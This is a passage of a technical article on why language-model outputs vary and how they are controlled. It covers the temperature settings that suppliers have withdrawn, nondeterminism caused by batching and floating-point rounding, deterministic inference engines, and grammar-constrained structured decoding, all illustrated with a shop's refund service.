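Voting amplifies the most common answer. In the teapot case, the most common answer at T = 1 is "refund", which is wrong, so voting would make the service wrong more often. Voting helps only when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

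### Suppliers have withdrawn the setting

Developers who use hosted models often can no longer choose the temperature. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 got an error message that the model supports only the default value, 1. According to a table users compiled in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning is off.

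OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the same rule for the next generation. Developers must remove temperature and top-p from a request unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer. They must also remove the option that returns token probabilities, so the shop can no longer compare the probabilities of "deny" and "refund".

Anthropic made its change with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Requests to that model or its successor, Opus 4.8, fail with a 400 (bad request) error if they set a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the same restriction for those two models. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026, and its release notes do not announce that the settings have returned.

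| Model | Can a developer change the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 | No; a non-default value causes an error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | No; Anthropic tells developers to remove the setting |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Yes, but the text may lack Anthropic's watermark |

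The watermark in the last row is a hidden pattern that marks text as Claude's. Keeping an older model for its temperature setting works only until the supplier retires it. For example, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months later.

The looping results suggest one plausible reason for the change, which is that customers who set a reasoning model's temperature to zero out of habit could make the model worse. Some established advice is now out of date. Mahmoudi and colleagues treat an unset temperature as a fault in the code because defaults differ between suppliers and can change over time. Their tool flagged this fault in 73 of 200 open-source systems. A developer who follows their advice and sets the temperature to 0.2 now gets an error on the newer models.

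OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many suppliers, ignores the three settings on Claude Opus 4.7 without warning. The request succeeds, so the developer may not notice the problem as they would with an error. A shop that reaches the model this way could have "temperature: 0" in its code and logs even though the setting has no effect. It can check by sending an unclear message a few dozen times and counting how often each answer appears.

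### What reasoning effort controls

Both companies now offer an effort setting, which influences how much the model reasons before it answers. On the newest Claude models and on GPT-6.1 Sol, the levels are low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's *Effort* says the setting affects all the tokens in a response, including the reasoning, the reply and any calls to other software. It calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so a model may still reason at length about a hard problem at the lowest level. The only firm limit is a separate maximum on output tokens. That maximum covers the reasoning and reply together, so setting it low could cut a refund record off halfway.

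Temperature changes how the sampler draws from a given set of scores, whereas effort changes the text that comes before the answer, and therefore the scores themselves. If the model works out that 45 days is more than 30 before it writes the action, "deny" may become the top-scored token. More effort can therefore correct a wrong first choice, which a lower temperature cannot do. Less effort can make a wrong choice more likely. Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at the low effort level.

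But the effort setting does not make the service repeatable, because the sampler still draws at random. Two requests at the same effort level can lead to different reasoning and actions. Once the reasoning has reached a firm conclusion, the action may be almost certain, so most of the variation comes from whether the model reaches the same conclusion each time. The shop can measure this variation by repeating requests, but it has no setting that reduces it directly.

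The levels also do not carry over between models. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a program that does not set the level gets a lower one after an upgrade. At any level, however, Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Anthropic advises customers to rerun their tests across the levels whenever they change models.

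Anthropic recommends that developers who used temperature to shape a model's behaviour use instructions in the prompt instead. Instructions can make "deny" more likely for late claims, but there is no formula for how much more likely. A company that needs to set the temperature can run an open-weight model and control the sampler.

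## Why do identical requests still get different answers?

At a temperature of zero, no random draw remains, so if the refund service sent the same message twice to a model that still accepts this setting, it should get the same record twice. It often does, but not always. OpenAI's help page *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* recommends temperature 0 for repeatable results, then lists what to check if they still differ. They differ mainly because a server works on many customers' requests at once, and the number of requests slightly changes its arithmetic.

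### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for the scale. A computer that kept three digits would add 1,230 and 23.4, get 1,253.4 and store 1,250. Real formats keep more digits but also round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He of that AI company wrote in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

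```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1
```

Here 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first line, 0.1 is so small compared with 1e20 that rounding removes it. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1.

Language models commonly run in a number format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number after 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each is too small to have any effect, and the total stays at 1.

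A model computes many long sums for every token, usually on a GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Small programs called kernels carry out the sums, and a kernel divides its work differently depending on how much there is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a chip with two processors. If the row arrives alone, the kernel splits it so that both processors have work, and computes (a+b)+(c+d). If four rows arrive together, each processor takes whole rows and adds a+b+c+d from left to right. Both orders are valid, but the totals can differ in their last digits.

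How much work the server does at once depends on other customers. It processes requests in groups called batches, because GPUs are much more efficient that way, and requests join and leave the batch between tokens. The shop's message might run alone at four in the morning and with thirty others at noon.

The resulting differences in the logits are tiny and usually have no effect, but they can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. Under another configuration, the probabilities were 46.64 percent for "know" and 46.65 percent for "have". Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and every later token depended on that word.

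Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The lab got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so answers can diverge without the model making a mistake.

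### Why concurrency is not enough

Thinking Machines Lab points out that the kernels that compute a language model's logits normally don't add up results in the order that the GPU's parallel processors finish. Some other kernels do, and an older explanation attributes the differing answers to that unpredictable order. When the lab multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit. But the result for one row changed when it was multiplied together with 2,047 others instead of alone, even though each of these two calculations was repeatable.

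The server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests always produces the same set of outputs. But a customer sends only one of those requests and cannot see the others, so the rest of the batch is a missing variable, like the traces of chloride that disturbed the chemist's results in Ashby's book.

Kernels that give a request the same result whatever else is in the batch are called batch-invariant. When He replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. This is strong evidence for his account, since the new kernels still ran on many processors at once. Yuan and colleagues, whose paper appeared three months before He's post, gave the older explanation that the scheduling of parallel threads determines the order of additions. Their measurements fit either account, because the team deliberately changed the batch size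 and the hardware.

Hosted models also vary for other reasons. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks and found that the token probabilities fluctuated. It names batching and the routing of successive requests to different GPUs as causes. Some hosted reasoning models also sample randomly regardless of the customer's settings. DeepSeek's documentation says its reasoning model accepts a temperature setting but ignores it. When *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) sent that model the same problem twice at a nominal temperature of zero, both answers were correct but the derivations differed.

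### How much changes

Batching rarely changes any particular token. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched runs of five open-weight models with a repeatable reference run. While the two texts were still identical, the next token differed in 0.3 to 1.3 percent of steps. For four of the models, at least 94 percent of these changes were swaps between the two highest-scoring tokens.

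As with random sampling, small chances of a change add up over an answer. If each step had an independent 0.5 percent chance of changing the token, a 200-token answer would have a 63 percent chance of at least one change. After the first change, the texts rarely converge again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests alone and then again in changing batches. Hundreds of tokens typically matched before the first difference, but for most requests almost none matched between the first difference and the second.

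The risk varies widely between tokens. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeated prompts 50 times alongside other requests and recorded the token probabilities. They tested four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of GPU. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The logits varied by similar amounts across the whole range, so the difference comes from the softmax. With two candidate tokens, raising one token's logit by 0.1 raises its probability from 50 to 52.5 percent, but only from 99 to 99.1 percent.

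In the refund service, the kettle message is therefore fairly safe if the model strongly favours "refund". A message for which "refund" and "deny" are almost equally likely could get either answer, depending on traffic. Fu and colleagues suggest that engineers could estimate this risk from the token probabilities of a single run. A shop can do this if it runs its own model, but not if it uses a hosted model that no longer returns probabilities.

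Reasoning models are more prone to this variation because they write thousands of tokens before answering. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations. The length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. The two models without long reasoning had standard deviations below 2 points.

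The 9-point figure needs some care because the contest has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point, even though more than 90 percent of its answers differed somewhere in the text. The experiment also changed the hardware, which a team with its own server would seldom do between requests.

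In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of traffic by changing only the load. They gave two models the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic questions, either 8 at a time, 64 at a time, or all at once. Both models used greedy decoding and ran on the same machines throughout.

| Model | Problems where the text changed | Problems where the final answer changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
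|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 | 16 | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

Accuracy stayed almost flat because some answers went from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right. The shop's estimate that 12 percent of records fail would therefore probably still hold when the server is busy. But with the Qwen model, 2.5 percent of the final answers depended on how busy the server was, which a customer would not consider a good reason for being refused a refund.

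### What it costs to remove the variation

The simplest remedy is to process every request alone, but this gives up the efficiency of batching. Most work has instead gone into batch-invariant kernels, which always add numbers in the same order, even when another order would be faster for the current batch. With the first version from Thinking Machines Lab, a job that normally took 26 seconds on one GPU took 55, and an improved kernel reduced this to 42.

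The two leading open-source serving engines, vLLM and SGLang, have since built deterministic modes. LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, reports in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that SGLang's mode slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by an average of 34 percent. In the paper's hardest test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode produced one. The deterministic mode also works above temperature zero, because each request can carry its own seed for the random draws. LMSYS still recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* labels that engine's version a beta.

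All the requests in a batch share the same kernels, so one customer's need for repeatability can slow down everyone else. Gond and colleagues measured this in SGLang. Ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh raised the total to 931. When the eleventh request needed a repeatable answer, the total was about 415 instead, roughly 56 percent lower.

Their own system, LLM-42, avoids this by checking tokens after generating them. It generates text with the fast kernels, then recomputes a few dozen tokens at a time in a pass of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. It keeps the tokens that match and starts again from the first that does not. Only requests that need repeatability are checked, so in the same test LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. Chu and colleagues check only the steps where the top two logits are close. This recovered full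 repeatability with checks on 15 to 19 percent of steps for two ordinary models, but a reasoning model had so many near-ties that it needed checks on half of its steps.

Another approach keeps the fast kernels and controls their input. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad every batch to 256 places with dummy entries so that the kernels always compute in the same order. This improved throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, by 15 to 324 percent over batch-invariant kernels. The method suits large jobs that fill most of the places. With only one active request, the padding wastes so much work that the method is slower than batch-invariant kernels.

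Xin and colleagues have come closest to normal speed with their system, Detent. They observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Variation arises when the engine chooses a kernel and its settings based on the batch. Detent finds the few values through which the batch affects this choice and fixes them before the service starts. With Detent, each output token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as on the standard engines, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times in the engines' own deterministic modes.

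The upper end of that range seems hard to reconcile with a slowdown of 34 percent, but the most extreme gaps come from runs in which requests arrived faster than the slower mode could serve them, so the queue kept growing. The models were also larger and ran on four GPUs. With an 8-billion-parameter model on a single GPU, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode raised the median response time by 39 to 49 percent, much closer to the LMSYS figure. A small shop with a small model might therefore get repeatability with an increase of less than 50 percent in median response time, even without Detent. Detent also needs tuning to the expected traffic. In the worst mismatch tested, settings tuned for short chats made work on long documents take about four times as long as it would with the right settings.

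Engineers can also make the rounding errors smaller instead of fixing the order. The FP32 format uses 32 bits per number, twice as many as BF16. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, switching from BF16 to FP32 cut the share of diverging answers on the set of 500 problems from over 90 percent to 2.2 percent. FP32 also roughly doubled memory use and running time. A compromise called LayerCast stores the parameters in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4 percent. Neither method guarantees identical answers, but both reduce differences between types of GPU, which batch-invariant kernels do not address.

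### What each guarantee holds fixed

A promise of repeatable output depends on what may change between two runs. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) formally defines determinism for a fixed model, with everything about the installation that can affect the model's numerical results also fixed. The system is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state get bit-for-bit identical logits, and the same tokens, at every position that both reach. The definition compares only these shared positions because one run may stop early.

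This definition covers more than the batch. A server may split a long prompt into pieces of different sizes. It may also reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text, which could happen in the refund service if every request opened with the shop's rules. Either choice can change the order in which numbers are added.

Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes that ship with vLLM and SGLang against such changes, using two kernel options for each engine. With Llama3.1-8B, three of the four combinations matched in every comparison. The fourth, in SGLang, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between text the model had just generated and the same text supplied as part of a prompt. With Gemma3-4B, all four combinations showed mismatches in every category of test. One reason is that a kernel used the longest text in the batch to decide how to handle Gemma's limited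 attention window, so a long message could affect a short one in the same batch. vLLM's documentation lists a Gemma 2 model as validated, but no Gemma 3 model.

These mismatches are in the logits, and many would not change a token, but they show that engineers cannot assume a deterministic mode works for every model. Xin and colleagues found that both engines' deterministic modes were batch-invariant for the Qwen and Llama models they used. But SGLang's seeded sampling gave different results when another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p.

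Qin and colleagues' proof for their engine, Vosti, has two parts. The first shows by induction that if the stored results are correct before a step, they are still correct after it, whatever the scheduling. The second shows that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a given request. The proof holds only if the compiler and the GPU behave as expected, and it covers only kernels written in a restricted form. Vosti also passed all 5,488 test comparisons across seven models. It generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes and both engines' normal modes.

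| Method | What may change between runs | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's seed setting | Nothing with certainty | Seed, request settings and backend configuration, and even then only "mostly" identical |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Batch size and order of requests | Model, hardware, software version, sampling settings and seed |
| CoRun | Other requests, place in the batch, order of arrival | The same, plus the number of GPUs that share the model |
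| Detent | Other requests, reuse of stored results | Model, engine build, GPUs, seed and the values fixed in advance |
| Vosti | Other requests, splitting of prompts, reuse of stored results | Model, number format, kernels, compiler, hardware and sampler state |

The first row describes what a company that rents its model may get. A seed fixes the random draws, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that it does not remove the numerical differences. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* offers only a "best effort" and describes a fingerprint that changes when the company alters its servers. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* states that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint match. The shop cannot switch on batch-invariant kernels on its supplier's computers, so it has to ask whether the supplier offers them.

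Every row of the table assumes that the hardware stays the same. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) distinguishes variation within one implementation from disagreement between two implementations that are each perfectly repeatable. A team that replaces its GPUs or upgrades its inference engine should therefore expect some answers to change once and then stay the same.

### What the shop gains from repeatability

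Suppose a shop refunded a customer 400 dollars for a 40-dollar kettle because a language model recorded the wrong amount. If the server's outputs don't depend on traffic, the shop can reproduce the faulty record, provided it logged the exact prompt, seed and settings and still has the same engine and hardware. It can then remove one part of the prompt at a time until the amount comes out right. On an ordinary server, a second run might give the correct amount because traffic was lighter, so the shop could not tell whether its change had fixed anything.

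Regression tests, which are saved cases that engineers rerun after every change to check whether anything has broken, benefit in the same way. If the shop edits one sentence of its prompt and 6 of 500 saved messages get a new action, the edit must be the cause if the system is repeatable. Without repeatability, exact comparison of whole texts would be useless, because load alone changed the text of 60 percent of the Qwen model's answers. Gond and colleagues argue that evaluation runs, safety audits and regression tests need bit-level repeatability, but that most other requests do not.

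Some tasks, such as estimating a failure rate, don't require repeatable outputs. To measure accuracy, Yuan and colleagues recommend doing several runs with random sampling and reporting the average with error bars, if there is enough computing power. A single repeatable run gives an exact score, but that score depends partly on how near-ties between possible next tokens happened to fall.

Repeatability does not make an answer right: an engine that returned zero for every logit would satisfy the definition of Qin and colleagues.

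Stable results on one prompt don't show how a model will respond to a slightly different one. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes from the same experimental data under two similar prompts. Each prompt gave highly stable results over repeated runs, but the selections differed between the prompts. The wordings differed a little in emphasis, so part of the change may have been a reasonable response to the instructions. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) changed only the separator between the examples in a prompt, which doesn't alter the instructions, and accuracy still shifted by as much as 30 percentage points. The review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) calls the problem well documented and cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a much older model.

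The shop can fix the wording of its own instructions, but its customers write the rest of the prompt. Two customers whose kettles have the same damage might describe them as "cracked" and "split", and a service that always gives the same answer to the same message could still refund the first customer and refuse the second every time. Rerunning saved messages would never reveal this, because each one would get the same answer as before. To find such cases, the shop has to add reworded copies of its test messages and check that the service takes the same action on each copy as on the original.

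## How does structured decoding force an output into a required form?

Before the sampler chooses each token, structured decoding blocks every token that would break the schema. This stops a model from replying in prose when the payment program needs JSON, which neither a low temperature nor a repeatable server can do. A completed record then has the right form however the model scored the tokens, although suppliers list several situations in which it may not. A correctly formed record can still specify the wrong refund.

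### The algorithm

Software called a grammar engine first compiles the schema, turning it into rules that it can check quickly after every token. The decoding loop then runs as follows:

```
compile the schema and start at the beginning of the record
repeat:
    compute the logits for the next token
    work out which tokens the schema permits at this position
    set the probability of every other token to zero
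    rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1
    sample a token and append it to the text
    advance to the new position in the record
until the sampler picks the end-of-sequence token
```

Engineers call the list of permitted and blocked tokens a mask. If m_i is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a blocked one, masking changes the probability of token i from p_i to q_i:

```
q_i = m_i × p_i / (m_1 × p_1 + m_2 × p_2 + ... + m_V × p_V)
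```

Engines usually apply the constraint to the logits instead. As *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) describes, they add 0 to the logit of each permitted token and minus infinity to all the others. Because the exponential of minus infinity is zero, the ordinary softmax then gives the same result as the formula, and blocked tokens keep zero probability even when the temperature is raised.

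The engine permits a token if the text so far, with that token added, could still grow into a valid record. For the kettle message, generation might go like this, leaving out spaces and some of the steps:

| Text so far | Some permitted tokens | Some blocked tokens | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` `{"` | `Happy` `Sure` | `{"` |
| `{"` | `act` `action` | `refund` `amount` | `action` |
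| `{"action` | `"` `":` `":"` | `s` `}` | `":"` |
| `{"action":"` | `refund` `deny` `escalate` | `approve` `maybe` | `refund` |
| `{"action":"refund` | `"` `",` `","` | `able` `}` | `","` |
| `... "amount":` | `4` `40` `400` | `forty` `$` | `40` |
| `... "amount":40` | `0` `.` `,"` | `dollars` `}` | `,"` |
| `... "reason":"` | nearly all ordinary text | a raw line break | `Item` |
| `... within 30 days.` | more text, `"` `"}` | a raw line break | `"}` |
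| the complete record | end-of-sequence | `Thanks` `{` | end-of-sequence |

JSON allows fields in any order, but OpenAI and Anthropic generate required fields in the order of the schema, so "amount" cannot come first.

The choice of action is the step that matters most to the customer. Suppose that without a mask the model would give "approve" 40 percent, "refund" 30, "deny" 20, "escalate" 5 and everything else 5. The mask permits only "refund", "deny" and "escalate", which add up to 55 percent. Dividing each by 0.55 gives "refund" 54.5 percent, "deny" 36.4 and "escalate" 9.1. "Refund" is still 1.5 times as likely as "deny", but the chance of a denial has risen from 20 to 36 percent. The formula ignores meaning, so it divides the 40 percent from "approve" among all three actions, though "approve" means much the same as "refund".

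*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the change at a single step as log(1/α), where α is the share of probability the model gave to the permitted tokens. That is 0.60 in this example and would be only 0.01 if α were 99 percent. The shop can raise α by listing the three permitted words in its prompt. The paper proposes letting the model write an unconstrained draft first, which makes the permitted tokens more likely when the record begins.

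### Why tokens make this hard

The refund schema has a fixed depth, so a finite automaton can check it. A finite automaton is a set of states connected by arrows, each labelled with a character. The engine follows the arrows as the text grows, and the labels on the arrows leaving the current state are the characters allowed next. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) presents the automaton-based method used in the open-source library Outlines.

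A finite automaton stores only its current state, so it cannot count open brackets when the nesting has no limit. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a web page whose elements can contain other elements of the same kind. OpenAI therefore converts each schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves. To follow such a grammar, a parser keeps a stack, which lists the parts it has begun but not finished.

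The rules describe units such as a field name, a colon or a number, but a model's tokens do not match these units. In the third row of the table, the token `":"` closes the field name, supplies the colon and opens the value. A tokenizer might also split "escalate" into "esc", "al" and "ate". *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a parser does not advance until a unit is complete. The engine therefore also needs a lexer, which tracks the position inside the unfinished unit. After "esc", the lexer already rules out "refund" and "deny", although the parser has not advanced.

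A correct mask must include tokens that cross the boundary between one unit of the grammar and the next. Permitting only tokens that end where a unit ends would force the model to spell out text in pieces it rarely saw in training, and *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such misalignment can significantly reduce accuracy. To include the tokens that cross boundaries, an engine must check the characters of every token in the vocabulary against the grammar. If a simple engine did this at each step, a short record of 40 steps would require four million checks with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

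Blocking a token can also change a value. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write 89,000, but JSON doesn't allow commas inside numbers. Once the engine blocks the comma, the model might continue with the wrong digits and write 890000.

### How engines cut the cost

Most of the time saved comes from doing the checks in advance. For a finite automaton, an engine can work out the permitted tokens for each state once and then look them up. A grammar with a stack is harder, because the permitted tokens may depend on everything the parser has left open. XGrammar (Dong et al., 2024) sorts the tokens at each position into those that are always valid, those that are never valid, and those that depend on context. Inside the "reason" text, for instance, the word "cracked" is always valid, a raw line break never is, and the token `"}` is valid only if no further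 fields have to follow. XGrammar stores the answers for the first two groups and checks only the third during generation.

This works well when every request uses the same schema, as in the refund service. Agents are harder because each request may offer the model a different set of tools, each with its own schema. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 requests that each drew 500 tools at random from a pool of 1,908. No request could reuse another's complete grammar, but about 96 percent of the smaller structures inside the grammars had appeared before. The XGrammar-2 engine stores the masks for those structures and computes any missing mask only when generation needs it. In the paper's tests on tool calls, it compiled a grammar in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original XGrammar. With models of up to 8 billion parameters, total response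 times were within 6 percent of those for unconstrained generation. The serving engines vLLM and SGLang include XGrammar-2.

Other current engines use different methods. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) lists llguidance and Formatron, which build the mask from a parser that advances with the text, and Pre³, which uses a restricted type of grammar that leaves the parser only one possible move at a time. CFGzip, from *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026), merges tokens that the grammar treats alike and reduces a leading engine's overhead by a factor of 9 to 45. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines the conditions for all tokens into one test of the parser's stack. It computes masks up to 700 times faster than earlier methods for programming languages and up to 30 times faster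 for JSON schemas. The gains are largest for complicated grammars, so a shop with a three-field record would notice little difference.

An engine can make generation faster than it would be without a schema. In the refund record, the text `","amount":` has to follow the action, so the engine can append all of it at once. The network then reads these tokens together, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. The Guidance library does this. In early 2025, Geng and colleagues measured a median of 6.4 milliseconds per token with Guidance on function-call schemas, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints.

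### The distortion

Masking permits any token that can still lead to a valid output, however unlikely the model is to produce a valid ending after it. Suppose the model chooses A as its first token 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent of the time. Without constraints, it would reach a valid ending 1 percent of the time after A and 100 percent of the time after B. Both tokens can lead to a valid output, so the mask permits both, and A still begins 90 percent of outputs. The engine then forces all of those outputs into the valid ending that the model would rarely have written after A.

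The alternative is to use no mask, discard invalid outputs and draw again. Out of 1,000 draws, 900 begin with A, and 9 of these are valid. All 100 that begin with B are valid. So 9 of the 109 valid outputs, or about 8 percent, begin with A. This method keeps valid outputs in the same proportions as the model produces them without a mask, but each valid output takes about nine draws.

This could happen in the refund service if the model gave a high probability to sending a new kettle, an action the schema does not offer. Suppose A is the token "re", which the model nearly always continues as "resend", and B is "escalate". The mask permits "re" because "refund" also starts with it, but then allows only "fund" to follow. The shop therefore issues a refund in 90 percent of runs, even though the model would nearly always have completed the word as "resend". If the service instead discarded invalid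 outputs and sampled again, 92 percent of the valid records would go to a member of staff.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction. Let h be the probability that the model, left unconstrained, finishes with a valid output. The correct probability of the next token v is then:

```
p(v) × h(text so far plus v) / h(text so far)
```

For A this is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, or 8.3 percent. If all the permitted tokens have the same h, masking gives the correct probabilities. A prompt that makes valid records very likely from any starting point therefore removes most of the distortion. When h differs between tokens, the distortion has no natural limit. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that masking does not choose a branch less often when its valid endings become rarer. Even if only one in a million continuations of A were valid, masking would still return A 90 percent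 of the time.

Grammar-aligned decoding, a term from Park and colleagues (2024), aims to sample valid outputs in the correct proportions. Calculating h exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, which is infeasible for a real grammar. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts by assuming that all continuations are valid. After each output, it lowers its estimates of h based on how much probability the blocked tokens had. In the example, a single visit to A would reveal that 99 percent of the probability leads to invalid outputs. Real grammars have far more branches, and according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

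Özgü and colleagues tested ASAp with a limit of 100 samples on 14 small grammars for logical formulas. ASAp averaged 16.6 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking, and on 11 of the 14 grammars it was further from the correct proportions than masking. With a full grammar for SQL, a language for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output.

Researchers have since looked for approximations that need less computation. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* uses a Markov chain, which starts from a valid output and repeatedly proposes changes to it. Sequential Monte Carlo methods extend several partial outputs in parallel and favour the more promising ones. SHIM, the method of Özgü and colleagues, learns to estimate h before generation begins. It takes 1,000 unconstrained outputs, checks which are valid, and fits a small statistical model that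 predicts validity from the parser's state, the lexer's state and the next token. During generation, it adds the logarithm of this prediction to each permitted token's logit.

The simpler version of SHIM took 2.5 seconds per output and came closer than masking to the correct proportions on most of the 14 grammars. The results on four SQL queries were mixed, and the tests used only one model, an older one with 7 billion parameters. Still, fitting takes at most five minutes per grammar, which would suit a shop that uses one schema for every message. It is less clear whether the shop would get better decisions, because Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, attribute only a small part of the accuracy lost in required formats to masking. Two of the three had worked with Park on grammar-aligned decoding.

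### How much of a schema do engines enforce?

A mask enforces a schema only as accurately as the engine translates it. Geng and colleagues tested this in early 2025 with JSONSchemaBench, a collection of 9,558 real schemas from sources such as public code repositories, function-call data and server configurations. They compared four open-source frameworks (Guidance, Outlines, llama.cpp and XGrammar) and the structured-output features of OpenAI and Google's Gemini.

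A framework's declared coverage is the share of schemas that it accepts without an error. Its empirical coverage is the share for which the output in the experiment was actually valid. Dividing the second by the first gives the compliance rate, which estimates how far an engineer can rely on a framework once it has accepted a schema. The table shows the results for function calls and for schemas with 100 to 500 fields:

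| Framework | Function calls: declared | Empirical | Compliance | 100–500 fields: declared | Empirical | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 98% | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 97% | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 96% | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 93% | 69% | 28% | 41% |
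| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 100% | 9% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | 100% | under 1% | – | – |

The two companies accepted few of the difficult schemas, but when OpenAI accepted one, the output was valid. The open-source frameworks accepted far more but failed more often afterwards. For a payment system, an error at the start is usually better than an invalid record later. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the open-source frameworks ran with a model of only 1 billion parameters. Each schema also got only one output, so empirical coverage can miss faults that another output would have exposed.

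Outlines failed mostly because it ran out of time. The experiment allowed 40 seconds for compilation and another 40 for generation, and some common features took Outlines up to ten minutes. XGrammar tended to accept features that it did not fully enforce. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories, it allowed invalid output in 38 and gave compilation errors in only 3. Guidance allowed invalid output in 1 category and gave compilation errors in 25. An engine can also block valid records, which a shop would find hard to notice because every record it received would pass the check.

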